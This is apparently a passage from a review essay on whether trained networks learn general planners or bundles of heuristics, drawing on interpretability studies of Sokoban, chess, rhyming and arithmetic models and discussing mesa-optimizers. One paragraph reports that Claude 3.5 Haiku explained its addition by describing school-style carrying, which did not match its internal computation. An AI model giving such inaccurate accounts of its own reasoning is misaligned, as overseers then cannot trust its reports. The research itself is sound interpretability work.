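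The timing alone doesn't show that a preference for compression causes the switch. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) proposes a theory in which compression is one consequence of the transition rather than its defining feature. The reversal experiments of Varma and colleagues are better evidence about the cause, because the networks switched methods as predicted when the number of examples was changed.

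### Strategies between a list and a general method

All these experiments support one part of the compression argument, that a shared procedure can replace many stored answers once there are enough tasks or examples. They provide much less evidence about planners, because a network that does regression or modular arithmetic receives no goal and chooses no sequence of actions. Ridge regression and the maze solver that uses elimination both solve a set of linear equations, but ridge regression produces a prediction rather than a plan, and the network never has to work out the consequences of its own actions.

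The tasks also leave out the main alternative to a planner, which is a compact heuristic such as the signposts or the left-hand rule in a maze. In modular addition, there seem to be few solutions between memorising and exact arithmetic. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation assumes there are no intermediate circuits. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that differ in efficiency and speed of learning, and such tasks may not produce a sharp switch.

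Wurgaft and colleagues likewise chose settings where two methods account for nearly all of a network's behaviour. They think their formula could be extended to another experiment, in which networks used four methods to predict random sequences. They also suggest that the same trade-off between fit and complexity may explain why networks in work on language learned either a bag of heuristics or the underlying grammar, depending on how diverse and complex the training data were. A comparable test for planning would need tasks where stored answers, heuristics and a planner lead to different choices in new situations, and where the heuristics are good enough to compete with the other two.

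## Planners and heuristics found inside trained networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Unlike regression and modular addition, Sokoban requires a sequence of actions, and its goal changes between levels because the targets are in different places. Researchers have examined networks that learned to play Sokoban, play chess or write rhymes. The compression argument predicts that such a network contains one planning procedure that takes the goal as an input. If Vendrov is right, researchers should instead find many separate rules, each useful in some situations.

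### Plans in a Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a type of network called DRC. The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

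The researchers first trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict something from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and received only the network's numbers for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

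A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activations to indicate the long one. When they edited the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when the edit targeted the player's path, and in 80.6% when it targeted a box's path. Edits based on untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The plans also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation. This improvement would not be expected if the network only looked up stored moves.

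In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how another DRC network builds its plans. They sorted its 96 channels, which each hold one number per square, by what the numbers seemed to mean. In 59 of them, a high number at a square means a box or the player will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these path channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

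The network forms a plan roughly as follows:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend these pieces square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some kernels continue in a straight line and others turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along a blocked path and erase it, which lets another route take over.
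4. If two routes lead away from a box in different directions, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

This is a planner in Wentworth's sense, at least for one family of goals. The board shows where the targets are, and the same kernels find routes to them wherever they lie. It also does a little of what Vendrov calls search, because it compares competing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks they trained separately. Multiplying the kernels' weights by 1.4 enabled a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. It's hard to see how rules about particular 10-by-10 positions could be made to work on a larger board this way.

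The network has part of a world model, but that part is encoded in the same weights that do the planning. The kernel that extends a path to the right also encodes that pushing a box right moves it one square right. The network would probably fail Wentworth's test for modules, much as Flint's interleaved planner does.

Much of the reuse also comes from the network's design. A DRC network is built to apply the same kernels at every square and in every round, so it needs to learn a path-extending rule only once. Vendrov had already accepted that repeating networks like this have a stronger bias towards search. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, which has no repeated rounds. That makes the result less dependent on one architecture, though it still comes from one game.

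Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their network a mesa-optimizer. They argue that the path channels act somewhat like an estimate of how good each move is. But the training reward penalized every step, and the path channels don't record a route's length. The network prefers short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether the path channels' values amount to one. The evidence that the network contains a planner is much stronger, although the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

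### Look-ahead in chess

Chess has an opponent and more kinds of piece than Sokoban, so a compact general rule is harder to imagine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to imitate the judgements of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search. The resulting policy did no explicit search during play but still reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess.

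The policy can't have stored each training judgement separately, because there were 15 billion of them and its 270 million 16-bit parameters provide only 0.3 bits per judgement. But we can't tell from the rating whether the network learned a large set of heuristics or an internal search, so this example supports Vendrov less than the phrase "without search" suggests.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside a comparable network, the part of the engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves. It has 109 million parameters and gives its answer in a single pass. To get puzzles on which simple heuristics would probably fail, they chose about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

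The main method was activation patching. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one. If the network's answer changed, it had been using information at that square. The square where the player's second move would land mattered unusually much. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. Apart from the square of the first move and the square the researchers had altered, patching the most important other square lowered it only to about 37%.

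They also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the landing square of the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

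Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions. They followed a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disturbing the squares of one line often led the network to pick the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though a probe could decode the seventh only poorly.

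Cruz's results on reuse are mixed. The network seems to handle the player's third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, as one would expect if it reused a procedure along a line of play. But the attention heads involved depend on the kind of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and play then shifts to another square. In some other kinds of puzzle, no single head matters much. Disturbing one head at a time can miss a mechanism spread over many heads, so the network may still look ahead in those puzzles, but the results do not point to a single planner that serves every position.

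Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would have played after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. The moves got stronger with depth in a fairly orderly way, which suggests that these readings are meaningful even though the network never normally stops halfway.

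In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some middle layer had the right move but the final output didn't. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters, so this failure isn't rare. All the signs of look-ahead were present in the failed puzzles, though somewhat weaker. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the failed puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that its late layers favor safe play. When they shifted the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

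The chess network therefore contains both look-ahead and heuristics, one expected by each side of the debate, and the heuristics sometimes override the look-ahead. Safe play is a sensible rule in most positions, but the network applies it even where its look-ahead has found a better move. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed it controlled the network would predict the wrong move in thousands of these puzzles.

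### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models are a better place to look for a reusable planner because one network handles many kinds of task. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks some rhymes before writing the lines that end in them. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second that ended in "a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the end of the first line. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept. When the researchers replaced the planned word with another in 25 poems, the model ended its line with the new word 70% of the time, often with a different sentence structure. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not plan in the rest, or the method may have missed the features.

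Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal representation meets two conditions. It must cause the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning), and it must cause the model to produce earlier words that lead up to that word (backward planning). Being able to read the later word from the model's activity isn't enough, since a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future without planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes places where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where swapping the activity changes the rhyme.

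Hanna and Ameisen tested five models of the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose "an" over "a" because the word after the article is "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it produced the article. Switching such features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and making them five times as strong helped in cases where the models had failed. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to produce anyway.

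The models planned much less in rhyming couplets. They wrote most of the second line with little planning, then retrieved the sound to match from the first line near the end. When the researchers changed the features for that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, this is forward planning without clear backward planning.

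*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive. It covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reports that steering changes both the rhyme and the words that lead up to it. The two papers may disagree less than it seems, because Hanna and Ameisen also saw the earlier words change. They set a harder test by checking whether the changed words prepared for the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities" rather than one circuit for every planning task. Choosing an article and finishing a couplet involve different mechanisms, but in both, a feature for the planned word activates other features that choose the words before it. They suggest that a model learns to plan where planning reduces its training error most, and that a small model lacks the capacity to learn every case.

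This is some evidence against the compression argument, which implies more sharing when capacity is scarce, but it is limited for two reasons. Choosing a word in advance needs very little planning, so a shared planner would save few bits there. The method also traces influence between features while treating the model's attention patterns as fixed, so a shared mechanism that works by directing attention could go undetected.

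### Partial rules in arithmetic

According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm. The paper classifies individual neurons by the rule each one follows. For example, one neuron is associated with results between 4 and 6 and raises the probability of answers such as "5" and "05".

The Anthropic researchers found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features computed a rough sum, near 92. Another determined the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school, which doesn't match what the researchers saw inside it.

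These rules are more compact than a full addition table. A table for the last digits has 100 entries, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000. The model also uses the rule for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic exercises. It was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement, and when it worked out a journal's year of publication from the volume number. In the journal example, replacing it with the rule for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

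So a language model can reuse one part across unrelated subjects, as the compression argument predicts, and that part can be a small lookup table. This is the clearest evidence of reuse across domains in any of these networks, but it doesn't involve a planner or the consequences of an action.

### Learning to search a graph

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and finding a path through one is the same problem as finding a route through a maze. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers can learn to find these paths if the training examples are well chosen. The researchers also found that the trained network does this by merging short paths into longer ones.

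Merging suits a transformer because, if every layer can join two paths of the same length, the maximum path length doubles with each layer, as in the grid method for mazes. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites similar theoretical work in which the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with the graph's size.

But the networks had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and making the networks larger didn't help. Letting them write out intermediate steps didn't solve the problem on larger graphs either. So there is a compact planner that a transformer could carry out, but training often fails to find it, as Hubinger and colleagues had warned it might. The researchers leave open whether much larger models, networks that repeat their layers, or training that starts with easy cases would do better.

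In those experiments, the graph is part of the input. The 2025 paper studies transformers that receive the links one at a time as training examples, so they must store the graph in their parameters. Its title indicates that success depends on the kind of graph. A network that can search a graph in its input may not be able to search one stored in its parameters.

### Good predictions from a wrong map

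Even if training often fails to produce a planner, it might still produce an accurate world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests this with networks trained on sequences, such as the turns of taxi rides, and finds that a network can predict the next turn very well without having a consistent map.

If two taxi rides end at the same crossing, the same onward routes are possible however the taxis got there, while rides that end at different crossings should differ in at least one possible onward route. The researchers therefore check whether a network treats whole onward routes consistently, not just the next turn. On one measure, a network trained on random walks scored 100% when they checked only the next turn, but 50% on the full test.

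They did the same for the board game Othello. A network trained on synthetic games passed, while one trained on championship games failed. When the researchers replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, the first network kept producing almost perfectly legal games and the second failed at once. Strong players reach only a small part of the possible positions, so rules that work for championship games may fail in other positions. The variety of the training data seems to have determined whether the network learned the game's rules, which is consistent with the arguments about environment distributions.

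*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) instead tests how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn to predict the forces on a planet, because those forces explain its orbit. The network tested predicted orbits very accurately, but when the researchers trained it to predict forces and fitted a formula to its predictions, the formula was nonsense. An orbit is a regular curve, so a network could continue it from earlier positions without representing gravity. The paper also reports that networks that did better on this kind of test learned related tasks better.

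These results don't conflict with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires much more than predicting the next turn or a planet's next position. They do show that success on a narrow task is poor evidence of an accurate world model. Both tests compare a network with a model that the researchers chose, so they could miss accurate information that the network contains in another form or doesn't use on the new task.

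### One planner for several domains

A planner for one game is much weaker evidence for the compression argument than a planner used across several unrelated domains. The Sokoban planner handles many levels, but only levels of Sokoban, and the chess network plays only chess. Neither can show whether a network that had to play both games would build one planner or two. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning by a DRC agent in a second game, Mini PacMan, but write that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered". Hanna and Ameisen come closest to testing for reuse, and they found separate mechanisms in small language models.

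Models that reason in text could carry out a shared planning procedure in what they write. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes a model trained on planning problems from three domains. Before it acts, the model has to write down how actions change the state. It then explores plans in text by depth-first search, following one branch until it fails and going back to try another. Because the researchers taught the model to use this procedure in every domain, success would show that one procedure can serve all three, but not that pressure to compress would have produced it.

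A direct test would need a network that plans in two unrelated domains, such as Sokoban and delivery scheduling. Researchers could find the parts that build plans in one domain, disable them, and measure how much worse the network plans in the other. If the network uses a shared planner, its planning should get worse in both domains. Disabling parts that only read the input could have the same effect, so researchers should also test the network on problems in the second domain that need no planning. If the disabled parts are used only for planning, performance on those problems should hardly change.
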